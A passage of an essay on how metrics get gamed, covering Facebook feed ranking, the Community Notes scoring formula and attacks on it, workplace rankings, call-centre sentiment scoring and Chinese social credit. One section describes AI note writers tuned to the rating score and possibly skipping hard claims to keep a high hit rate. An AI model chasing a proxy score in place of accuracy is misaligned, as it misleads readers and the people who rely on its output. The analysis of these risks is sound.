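The two studies also measured different things. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after reading a tweet, while the election experiments surveyed general attitudes weeks or months later. A later experiment, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), changed only how many hostile political posts people saw. Participants who saw fewer reported about 5 points less anger while using the feed, but no clear difference in anger after the experiment. Feelings towards the other party did change, so changing the amount of hostility alone may have an effect that switching to a chronological feed hides.

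A more basic limit is that the 2020 experiments changed what volunteers saw without changing the incentives of the people who wrote the posts. Suppose the new ranking led a party to make 80% of its posts negative instead of 50%, and then selected among them so that 90% of those in a typical feed were negative. A volunteer with a chronological feed would still see 80%, because nearly all of the party's audience would have the ranked feed and the party would have no reason to become more positive. The experiment would find a difference of 10 percentage points, when the full effect of the ranking was 40 points, from 50% to 90%.

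Engagement ranking can therefore select hostile posts even if removing it from one person's feed for three months leaves that person's attitudes unchanged. Ranking might also affect polarisation by changing what people write, but that possibility is not evidence of a large effect. Neil Malhotra, one of the researchers, concluded in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that people may overstate social media's role in increasing polarisation, but added that it could still have created polarisation in the past. To measure the effect of ranking on what people write, Facebook would have to change the ranking for everyone in some regions and compare posts written there with posts written elsewhere.

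None of these studies shows whether friends became closer, which was the stated purpose of the change. A Facebook employee argued in May 2018 that ranking had made friendship less meaningful, because people can add friends freely if the software will hide their dull posts. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin note in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that colleagues disagreed.

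### Changing the formula

One part of the formula, downstream MSI (for "meaningful social interactions"), gave a post extra points if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would share it or comment on it. Tests showed that reducing these points for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

Staff then proposed to extend it to all subjects. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Anna Stepanov, who led the team, told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing this, but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook was therefore judging a repair to the metric by the metric itself. If quarrels were inflating the count, any repair that discouraged them would look like a loss.

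Extending the change mattered most in countries where Facebook's software was bad at recognising political posts. Facebook's internal memo *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* describes a one-month test in countries at risk of violence. Staff planned to compare three measures: dropping the downstream credit for all posts, slowing posts that were spreading quickly, and demoting posts that had already passed through two or more reshares. None of these requires software to classify a post's content, and Facebook had already found the third effective against inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

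Facebook also cut the weight of the angry reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and then to zero in the autumn of 2020. Nieman Lab (2021), drawing on a Washington Post report, says that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active as before. This is evidence that Facebook could fix at least some of its scoring without reducing engagement. Halving the scores of posts that the software classified as harmful worked less well, because some scores reached a billion and half of that was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

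From 2021, Facebook reduced the visibility of political content more broadly. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) found in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* that news also became harder to see, until Meta reversed the policy in January 2025.

Meta says its feed now combines more than 100 prediction models. One still predicts whether a user will "meaningfully interact" with a post. Another predicts how many further comments a post will get if the user comments on or shares it, which resembles the old downstream credit. A predicted angry reaction now lowers a post's position. Meta also asks some users whether a post was "worth your time" and uses their answers to predict what others will find worthwhile. It does not publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the surveys count relative to clicks and comments.

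Survey scores are harder to inflate by starting a quarrel, but ranking by them can hide opposing views. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets in their study by what users said they wanted to see, the selection became less angry and less partisan, mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. The selected tweets were almost as hostile to the reader's opponents as before. Bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other, is one attempt to avoid this result.

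## Ranking by agreement across opposed groups: Community Notes and its tests

Bridging-based ranking places content higher when people who usually disagree both approve of it, so a writer who pleases only one side gains little, even if that side is large. The best-known working example is Community Notes, the fact-checking scheme on X (formerly Twitter).

Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if it scores high enough. The scheme began in 2021 as Birdwatch. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn later generalised its method as bridging-based ranking.

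### How a note earns its place

A majority vote would let the side with more raters decide. Wojcik and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, avoided this by predicting every rating with a formula:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean is μ, and iᵤ is how generous the rater usually is. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ, and their product is positive when the two lean the same way. The note's own score, iₙ, reflects the support that viewpoint and generosity don't explain. X shows a note if iₙ is at least 0.40 and the note passes some further checks.

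The software chooses all these numbers together to bring the predictions as close as possible to the real ratings. It has no labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. It places raters along a single line based on how they rated earlier notes, and in practice their positions closely match their politics. If one camp likes a note and the other doesn't, the software accounts for the split mostly by assigning the note a strong viewpoint, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out, and the note's own score stays low.

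*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation for a single note as fitting a straight line to its ratings, with the raters' viewpoints on the horizontal axis. The note's score is the height of the line at the middle viewpoint, after subtracting μ and the raters' generosity. Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty of them have a viewpoint of −0.5 and 20 have +0.5, and μ and generosity add up to 0.2 for everyone.

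| | Helpful, larger camp | Helpful, smaller camp | Helpful, all raters | Height at the middle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.525 | 0.325 |
| Shared note | 75% | 70% | 74% | 0.725 | 0.525 |

The one-sided note is more popular overall but falls short of 0.40, while the shared note passes. The one-sided note would still fall short if a thousand more raters from the larger camp voted like the first 80, because the line wouldn't move.

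The example leaves out a correction for small numbers of ratings. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that X in effect starts every note with about nine ratings that pull its score towards zero. A note whose ratings would eventually justify a score of 0.50 gets only 0.35 after 20 ratings, and needs 36 to pass. The correction is a sensible defence against regressional Goodhart, since a few early ratings may be favourable by chance, but it delays good notes.

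### Accurate, but late and rarely shown

In 2024, Matthew Allen and colleagues examined notes that X had shown about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate. This is encouraging because the formula doesn't measure truth. But there are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines, and notes about a war or an election may be less accurate.

Notes also discourage people from spreading the posts they correct. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by X's own Community Notes team, cites two outside studies of this effect. In one, reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. In the other, spread fell by 62% on average, and the odds that the post's author would delete it roughly doubled.

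These effects come late because notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, according to Laprevotte, who also reports that about 80% of a post's engagement has historically happened before its note becomes visible. If a note halves the remaining fifth of the reposts, it prevents only about a tenth of the total. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* describes research by the think tank Demos, which found that notes were largely invisible to users during the riots in Britain in the summer of 2024 and failed to curb the false claims that fuelled the violence.

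Most notes never appear. By January 2025 contributors had written 1.85 million notes, and X was showing 7.9% of them. Another 4.0% had been rated not helpful, and the other 88.1% were still undecided. Some of the undecided notes were one-sided or poor, but many had stopped receiving ratings. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 undecided notes that had passed the other main checks, and found that a third would reach a score of 0.40 if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. Among those at least six months old, 44% had received no further ratings from eligible contributors after the first day.

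Laprevotte also tested a rule that publishes a note once its ratings are stronger, on eight measures, than those of several notes X has already shown. On past data, the rule added about 36,000 notes, which a sample of raters judged about as helpful as those that only X's system published. However, it missed a quarter of the notes X had shown, and it typically published the notes common to both systems only 0.9 hours sooner. Loosening the standard of proof can therefore increase the number of notes published more easily than it speeds up their publication.

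### Faking disagreement

On a website that ranks content by votes, a group can promote something by voting for it in large numbers. Under bridging-based ranking, the group's members must also look like people who normally disagree. That is harder, but the software infers raters' viewpoints only from their past ratings, so members could choose ratings that make them appear to disagree.

Selvam and colleagues, a team from Stanford and X, simulated an attack by accounts that had built up a false appearance of diversity. Fewer than ten extra ratings were enough to push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. So few ratings never worked on notes already scored as not helpful. The simulation used real past ratings but doesn't show that anyone has manipulated X this way. It also stopped once a note passed, whereas on X a newly visible note attracts more raters, who may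 vote it down again.

X responded by calculating a second score for each note, using only the ratings it had requested from contributors. If this score differs too much from the ordinary one, X holds the note back. An attacker can't choose whom X will ask, so a successful attack would need many more accounts. X also looks for groups of accounts that rate together suspiciously often.

Attackers may find it easier to hide a good note than to promote a bad one. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated raters who marked down helpful notes with a particular slant and rated everything else honestly. When these raters made up about 20% of the total, they suppressed every note they targeted without affecting the others. Across X as a whole, a fifth of all contributors would be an enormous number of people to coordinate, but it might take fewer in a small country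 or a rarely used language.

### Writers trained to win the score

Note writers have long had a reason to care about the score. According to *Community Notes* (2025), a volunteer's "writing impact" rises when a note earns helpful status and falls when raters reject one, and the most successful writers gain extra abilities on the site. People can write only so many notes, so *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes too, while only people rated them. X admitted the first AI writer that September.

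Columbia Journalism Review reported that, at an early stage, eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the notes the public saw each day. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of publicly visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. X's team built the most productive AI writer, which produced 52% of visible notes in June.

Miller and colleagues describe how this system targets the score. The team trained one of its models on what contributors had previously found helpful. Other models pick out posts likely to receive a successful note, reject weak drafts and delete notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three ratings. X also makes the score a target for AI writers by tying each one's daily quota to a hit rate, which is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by all the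 notes that count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

So far, raters like AI-written notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher on average. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger views, particularly on the right. Raters also described the AI notes as neutral and well sourced more often than the human notes.

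X nevertheless showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI notes usually came later, because X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, and the notes typically received fewer than half as many ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that, across all posts, X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones, but the AI and human writers were often writing about different posts.

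All these comparisons measure success by the same ratings that the AI writers are meant to earn. A model can learn to earn good ratings from both sides by being right, or by sounding neutral and citing respectable sources, and the ratings may not show which it did. The trials of police body-camera software had the same weakness. To find out, experts would need to check a random sample of AI notes for accuracy, as Allen and colleagues did for notes on vaccines.

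The quota could also divert effort, because a writer that wants a high hit rate has good reason to skip a false claim popular with one party and correct a fake animal video instead. R Street's figures suggest that AI writers don't simply avoid politics, since X showed 15.8% of their political notes and only 5.7% of political notes by people. But the figures don't record which false claims the AI writers passed over.

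AI writers had not driven out the volunteers by early 2026. R Street found that people wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, with no clear decline, while the AI share rose from 0.2% to 12.7%. AI writers have taken a much larger share since then. People are more likely to write again if X shows their first note, so volunteers could still stop writing if AI writers usually post a note first.

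### Meta's version

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and adopt community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It built its system on the algorithm X had published. By September 2026 the system had 1.4 million contributors, who had produced more than 50,000 notes, and Meta was starting tests in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The company also said more than 200 million Americans had seen a note in July.

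Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, objects that these figures are little evidence of effectiveness. They come to about one note for every 28 contributors. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, tried a more useful measure and found that notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. The sample is limited to that website, but it measures how much misinformation the notes miss, which a count of contributors can't do. These misses matter more if notes replace professional fact-checkers elsewhere. Bell (2026), in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, reports that Meta has suggested its remaining work with fact-checkers could end.

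Meta asked its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content policies, where it should not introduce notes. The board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* advised leaving out countries at war and those with a history of large disinformation networks. It also questioned whether a single scale of viewpoints can describe a society divided by language, religion and caste as well as politics. If the software detects the split between two large parties but misses the one between a majority and a minority, a note that insults the minority can appear to have support across opposed groups. Meta replied that it already tracks many of the factors the board recommended.

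### Does agreement favour the bland?

The one-sided note in the table could be a partisan sneer or a correct account of an election result that the losing side refuses to accept. The formula would hide it in either case, because the ratings would look the same. One organisation told the Oversight Board that notes therefore tend to appear on "soft" or low-stakes content, while highly polarising falsehoods often go unanswered.

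Defenders can reply that a correction accepted only by a politician's opponents would probably not persuade the politician's supporters, and that a scheme that published such corrections would soon lose one side's trust. Withholding such corrections is reasonable when the label appears under other people's posts. But it means the absence of a note is poor evidence that a post is true, and the posts for which readers most need guidance may be the least likely to get any.

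The objection is stronger when a platform ranks a whole feed this way. A note competes only with other notes on the same post, but a post competes with every other post for limited room in the feed. A post that everyone finds mildly agreeable could push out an important argument that half the audience dislikes.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative feeds in a six-month experiment that spanned the 2024 American election. The researchers recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension. Whenever someone opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which rearranged, removed or added posts before the person saw the feed. People kept the same kind of feed from the autumn until early 2025, and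 a control group kept the ordinary ranking.

The researchers chose two of the rankers themselves and three through a competition.

| Ranker | What it did | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No clear change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
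| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political posts with ones that defied expectations about liberals and conservatives | No clear change |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to value | No clear change |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics | −0.044 standard deviations |

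Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the drop equals roughly two and a half years of growth. People felt a little warmer towards their opponents and a little cooler towards their own side.

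The effects on time spent were small and mixed. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. A platform can't assume that a less divisive feed will reduce the time people spend there.

People also reported somewhat worse experiences. The researchers combined questions about meaningful connections, useful learning, upsetting events and content that was bad for the world into one index, which fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the fall, perhaps because news can be depressing and because these rankers added posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. One of the two rankers that clearly reduced polarisation therefore also worsened people's experiences.

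There was no clear effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party, support for political violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

The result on polarisation is believable but fragile. The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance, and with that many, one could easily reach the usual significance threshold by chance. Only 3,739 people completed the last survey, although dropout rates were similar in every group. But all five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, and the measured effect may have been weakened because the extension couldn't change what people saw on their phones, where most people do most of their scrolling.

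Diverse Approval is the closest of the five to Community Notes. It had no clear effect on polarisation, and it was the only one that clearly reduced time on X, possibly because agreeable posts are dull. But it relied on a language model's predictions of what an average Republican or Democrat would value, which the researchers had not systematically checked against real people. Its weak result is therefore not much evidence against ranking by actual approval.

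Piccardi and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect on X by varying only the number of hostile political posts in people's feeds. They also used a browser extension, so they didn't need the company's permission. After ten days with fewer such posts, people rated the other party about 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale. Because the two experiments agree, it is more likely that feeds can affect polarisation, despite the null results from Facebook in 2020. But Piccardi and colleagues pushed hostile posts down without rewarding posts that both sides liked, and in the longer experiment the ranker that only promoted constructive posts had no clear effect, so removing hostility may matter more than rewarding agreement.

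### A score that no author was chasing

As in the 2020 Facebook experiments, the people who wrote the posts did not know about the new scores, so they had no reason to change their posts. These experiments therefore tested bridging scores as proxies and provide very little evidence about how well the scores would work as targets.

Stray and colleagues expect the benefits to be larger if a platform ranks everyone's feed this way, because authors would react to the ranking. Politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively, and readers who had become less hostile would share fewer hostile posts. That could happen, since the complaints from political parties after Facebook's 2018 change suggest that authors adapt to a ranking.

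People could also tailor their posts to the classifier. A campaign could open an attack with a sentence about understanding the other side's concerns, then run the draft through a similar language model and adjust the wording until the score rose. The classifier would rate the post as more compassionate, but the post would leave its readers as angry as before. Good ratings from real people are harder to win this way, because an author has to persuade actual opponents to give them, and X can choose which people to ask for ratings.

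Community Notes is the better guide to what happens when people compete for a bridging score. It has survived several years of public use, with its code and data open to anyone who wants to attack it. But its writers compete to explain why a post is misleading, usually in a couple of sentences that cite a source. Politicians, influencers and advertisers competing for the top of a feed would have far more to gain, and readers would have no source to check.

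## Workplaces: ranked colleagues and machine-scored calls

Employees often compete for the same few promotions while relying on one another's help. Amazon, for example, sorts its staff into five performance tiers and fixes the percentage in each, according to Fortune (2025). An employee who helps a colleague can therefore lose out, as Anna did in the school example. Researchers have measured help more directly among ranked workers than among teachers.

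### Promotions and borrowed tools

Suppose two workers want the same promotion, and an hour of one worker's help adds one unit to the other's output. If the supervisor credits a share s of that unit to the helper and the rest to the rival, the helper's lead changes by

s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

Helping therefore hurts the helper's chances of winning the prize unless the supervisor credits them with more than half of the help they gave. That loss matters more when the prize is bigger. This is a simplified version of a model in Drago and Garvey (1993), *Incentives for Helping on the Job*.

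Drago and Garvey tested the idea with a 1988 survey of 23 Australian workplaces, where 839 of 2,066 employees gave usable replies. The survey asked how often fellow workers refused to let others use their tools, equipment or machinery, so nobody had to rate their own helpfulness. Of the 723 people in the main analysis, 56% answered "never". The researchers estimated the promotion prize in each workgroup by calculating how much more some members earned than their schooling, occupation, years in the job and similar factors would predict.

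People in groups with larger prizes were less willing to lend. Among groups with long-serving members, raising the prize from about $30 to $63 a week per member reduced the predicted chance that colleagues never refused to lend from 51.5% to 47.3%. The effect was weaker where the group often met its supervisor to discuss targets, perhaps because the supervisor then learned who had helped. Workers in groups with larger prizes were also absent less often, which suggests they put more effort into their own work. In the published version, Drago and Garvey (1998) again found that strong promotion incentives reduced help and increased individual effort, while piece rates and profit-sharing had little effect on help.

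This looks like effort diversion, and the evidence is unusually direct because nobody's pay depended on the answers about tools. But lending tools is only a small part of helping, and unexplained pay is a rough measure of a promotion prize. Employers who need their staff to help one another may also choose smaller prizes, so the prize may not have caused all of the difference.

### Undercounting a rival's work

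Colleagues who are ranked against each other can also make their rivals look worse. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, paid 160 students, in groups of eight, to print letters, address envelopes by hand and stuff them for 30 minutes. Each student then counted the other seven students' envelopes and rated the quality of one envelope from each pile. A postal worker later independently assessed the envelopes.

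Some students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others were paid the same way, but the most productive person in the group also won $25. In a third version, both the pay and the prize depended on the average of eight assessments, seven of which came from the student's rivals.

| Average per student | No prize | Prize, rivals' assessments ignored | Prize, rivals' assessments count |
|---|---|---|---|
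| Envelopes finished | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted for quality by the other students | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The prize raised output by about one envelope when an outsider judged the work, but when rivals judged it, students finished fewer envelopes than those offered no prize. They also credited one another with two fewer good envelopes than the postal worker did, and in nine cases a student reported that a rival had finished none. Rivals undercounted the most productive students the most.

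So the score no longer measured students' work reliably, and they also produced less. Only 60% of students in the third version said they had expected the others to report their output correctly, compared with 88% across the whole experiment. Once Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for this expectation, the drop in output disappeared, so they conclude that students worked less because they expected to be cheated. However, they asked about expectations only at the end, and students who had done badly may have preferred to blame their rivals.

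In another laboratory experiment, *Sabotage in Tournaments*, a wider gap between winners' and losers' pay increased both effort and sabotage. People sabotaged each other less when the experimenters called it "sabotage". These experiments mostly involve people who won't deal with each other afterwards, so colleagues who have to keep working together may be more restrained.

### Fruit pickers who held back for their friends

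On a British fruit farm, workers responded to relative pay by protecting one another. The farm paid each picker according to how much they picked compared with the average in the same field that day. Suppose the wage is £5 an hour multiplied by a picker's own output and divided by the average. Ten people who each pick 10 kilos an hour all earn £5 an hour, and they would earn the same for less work if they each picked 5 kilos. But if one speeds up to 10 while the others stay at 5, the average rises to 5.5, so the fast picker earns £9.09 and the others earn £4.55.

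For the pickers, this is a public goods game in which working slowly is the cooperative choice. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) reports that the average worker's productivity was at least 50% higher after the farm switched to a fixed rate per kilo, so fast pickers no longer lowered anyone else's pay.

Under relative pay, pickers held back most when they worked alongside friends, whereas under the fixed rate, who was nearby made no difference. They held back only when they could see one another, which suggests that they were not simply being kind. Each probably wanted to know that the others were also working slowly. The farm changed everyone's pay at once, so the comparison is between earlier and later weeks, but a seasonal change would not easily explain why friends mattered under only one scheme.

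The ranking failed here because the pickers kept cooperating despite it. An employer who judged teamwork by the amount of fruit picked would have concluded that they cooperated badly, when they were cooperating against the pay scheme.

### Paying and ranking teams

An employer could try to use such friendships by paying teams instead of individuals. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul returned to the farm in 2005 for *Team Incentives* (2012). Pickers worked in teams of five, shared the team's earnings equally and could change teams once a week if everyone in the new team agreed. The main danger, as with group bonuses for teachers, was free-riding, which friends seemed better at preventing among themselves.

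Partway through the season, the researchers began posting a daily chart of every team's productivity. Average productivity fell by 14%. Later they added a weekly cash prize for the best team, and productivity rose by 24% from that lower level, to roughly 7% above where it started.

The fall came mainly from people changing teams. Once the charts went up, good pickers left their friends to join other good pickers. The weakest teams got worse, while teams that stayed together worked about as hard as before. The prize made teams that stayed together 25% more productive, but it helped only the better teams. In a survey, fewer workers reported pushing their teammates to work hard or giving them instructions during the prize period than under plain team pay.

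The farm again changed the rules for everyone at the same time, and the experiment did not compare team pay with individual pay. But it does show that publishing a ranking can undermine team pay, even when no money depends on the ranking, by breaking up the friendships that kept people from free-riding. An employer who wants small teams to manage themselves may do better to keep the ranking private.

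### How software scores a phone call

Call centres used to judge their staff by having a supervisor listen to a few calls. Software can now score every call, so an agent's rating no longer depends on which calls the supervisor happened to hear. A sentiment program usually turns the recording into text, separates the agent's words from the caller's and rates each remark from negative to positive. Simple programs look words up in a list, while newer ones use a language model to account for context. Some also measure loudness, pitch, pauses and interruptions. The program then combines the ratings into a score for the call.

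Suppose a caller's broadband has failed and no engineer is free until Thursday. The program scores each of the caller's remarks +1, 0 or −1 and averages the scores.

| What the agent does | Negative remarks | Neutral remarks | Positive remarks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says Thursday, and explains how to get online by phone until then | 4 | 4 | 2 | −0.20 |
| Promises an engineer tomorrow without checking | 2 | 2 | 4 | +0.25 |

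The second agent scores better despite having helped less. When no engineer arrives, the caller rings back in a worse mood, and whichever colleague picks up gets the low score. Agents can also raise their scores by transferring angry callers to another department, repeating sympathetic phrases, or ending with a question that most people answer with "yes, thank you". An employer could discourage some of this by counting repeat calls about the same problem against the agent who took the first call.

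### Agents who cannot see the rules

For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 workers at British call centres in November 2025. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents were under constant voice recording, which typically included sentiment analysis. They also interviewed union representatives from eight call centres, who said that sentiment-related measures could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%.

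Some workers' scores had dropped since the software arrived, and they could not find out why. Managers and suppliers usually told them that the program analysed only the technical content of a call. Many representatives doubted this and suspected that the program also judged tone and might penalise certain accents or neurodivergent staff. Many managers seemed to have little idea how the scores worked.

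Keeping the criteria secret makes deliberate gaming harder, but it also keeps honest agents from learning what to improve. As with Houston's secret teacher scores, people may start avoiding anything that could lower their scores, such as staying on the line with a distressed caller.

In some of the call centres, agents could ask a manager to review a call that had scored badly. Pannini and Benassi found that workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge scores easily and a manager could correct mistakes. This suggests the system seemed fairer to them, but it doesn't show whether callers got better help. Reviews requested by agents also correct only the scores that are too low, because nobody will appeal against a high score for an empty promise. To catch those, a manager would also have to check a random sample of high-scoring calls.

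### Microsoft's Productivity Score

Microsoft once offered employers a tool that came closer to counting cooperation directly. Productivity Score tracked how staff used Microsoft's office software and went on general release in November 2020, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Removes Potential Snooping Capability from Productivity Score* (2020). TechRadar's *Microsoft turns down individual tracking in workplace software following outcry* lists its categories as communications, meetings, content collaboration, teamwork and mobility. The overall score described the whole organisation, but administrators could also see what named employees had done over 28 days, such as how often they had sent chat messages.

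Microsoft (2020) defended the general idea with research suggesting that people who share files in the cloud, instead of emailing attachments, can save up to 100 minutes a week. That supports encouraging the habit, but not judging people by it. Like the count in the office channel, the score did not include help given in person. It also depended on how much people used Microsoft's products.

On 24 November the privacy researcher Wolfie Christl criticised the tool in a post that OnMSFT reproduced. A week later Microsoft removed the names and limited the measures to totals for the organisation. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft anonymises Productivity Score feature after privacy backlash*, the company said the score "was never designed to score individual users".

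Removing the names took away employees' reason to inflate their own counts, though an employer could still press everyone to raise the total. The objections were about privacy, and nobody seems to have measured whether people worked differently with colleagues while their names were visible.

### Amazon's AI leaderboard

Employers have more recently started counting how much their staff use AI. Amazon's leaderboard, Kirorank, ranked employees by their activity on Kiro, the company's AI tool for software developers. It measured use rather than cooperation, but it is a well-documented example of how quickly people can game a workplace count. The ranking depended on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, so a person could rise in it by making the tool process more text, whether or not the result was useful.

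heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* relays Financial Times reporting that employees set AI agents to work on unnecessary tasks to improve their positions. Amazon had to pay for the computing. It closed the board in May 2026, and Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Some employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, including one who cheated after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

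It is less clear who turned the count into a target. Amazon said a group of employees had built the board and that it was never an approved tool. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that the company also told staff usage would not affect their performance reviews, but several believed their managers were watching anyway. Amazon had separately set a goal for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. An informal ranking can therefore work as a target even if the employer attaches no reward to it, as long as people suspect it matters.

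Meta's staff had built a similar board, "Claudeonomics", which covered about 85,000 workers and recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. It was taken down in April after press reports. The total can't show how much of the activity was useful without a record of what those tokens produced.

Amazon has since adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks how regularly developers use AI for useful code. Tilo (2026) reports in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* that Amazon published a memo to its engineers in October 2026 calling cruder metrics, such as token use, "deeply flawed". The memo also said that these metrics had correlated well with results, and that engineers could use them with care when thinking about their careers and their organisation's performance.

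Given Goodhart's law, a past correlation is weak support for that. The memo's advice to managers is better. They are to check whether the teams that use AI most also deliver more, which would catch the kind of extreme use that Kirorank encouraged.

### European rules on scoring workers

The European Union has written human review into law, but the rules depend on the type of worker. The Platform Work Directive covers delivery riders, drivers and others who find work through digital platforms, including many who are self-employed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

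Under the directive, a platform must tell workers which automated systems monitor or evaluate them and the main criteria those systems use, including the role of customers' ratings. Workers can demand an explanation of an important decision and ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. The platform may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. The directive gives none of these rights to employees of an ordinary call centre, because their employer isn't a platform.

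Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as the sound of a voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban generally doesn't cover programs that analyse only a transcript. The European Commission's guidelines say that a call centre may use voice software to track its customers' emotions, though not its employees', so an employer might still score an agent by how angry the callers sound.

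Such a system would probably count as high-risk, a category that includes AI used to evaluate workers' performance or decide on promotions. Employers who use high-risk systems will have to put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs and tell workers and their representatives about the system before using it. Workers will also be able to ask for an explanation of decisions that seriously affect them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them until December 2027.

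Britain has no law specifically on AI. Its data protection law lets people contest significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but an employer can argue that a manager's approval of the scores counts as such involvement. Pannini and Benassi call for stricter requirements, and say that employers often consulted workers' representatives only after deciding to adopt the software. Earlier consultation would also let both sides ask staff, before the scoring starts and again a year later, how readily colleagues help one another.

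## Points for good citizenship: Chinese city schemes and the European ban

An employer's score covers people only at work, but some Chinese local governments have scored residents on how they drive, repay loans, treat their parents and help their neighbours, and combined the results into one number. China has no national score for every citizen, although foreign news reports have often described these local schemes that way.

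"Social credit" is a loose name for several things. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, lists four: blacklists for serious legal violations, a government-run system of financial credit reports, commercial scores from technology firms, and city schemes that reward and punish everyday behaviour. Only 19 of about 330 cities had such a scheme. Governments also keep files on businesses, and Jiangsu province alone had records on 3.73 million companies by the end of 2020. According to MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, the original national plan never included an all-encompassing score for individuals.

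The blacklists mostly enforce existing law, though they can do serious harm, since people who defy a court order to pay a debt may be unable to buy plane tickets. Only the city schemes tried to express good citizenship as a number.

### Suining's published grades

Suining, a county of about 1.3 million people in Jiangsu, began collecting data for its scores in January 2010. Knight (2025) reports in *Trust is good, control is better* that local officials blamed the county's economic troubles partly on its people, whom a Party book called "fond of arguing, combative and highly litigious". Everyone started with 1,000 points, and the rules listed 29 acts that could each change the total by 10 to 100 points. Residents lost 35 points for breaking the one-child policy, 50 for theft or a traffic offence, and 100 for spreading false information. They could gain points by volunteering, winning awards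 or helping to care for orphans.

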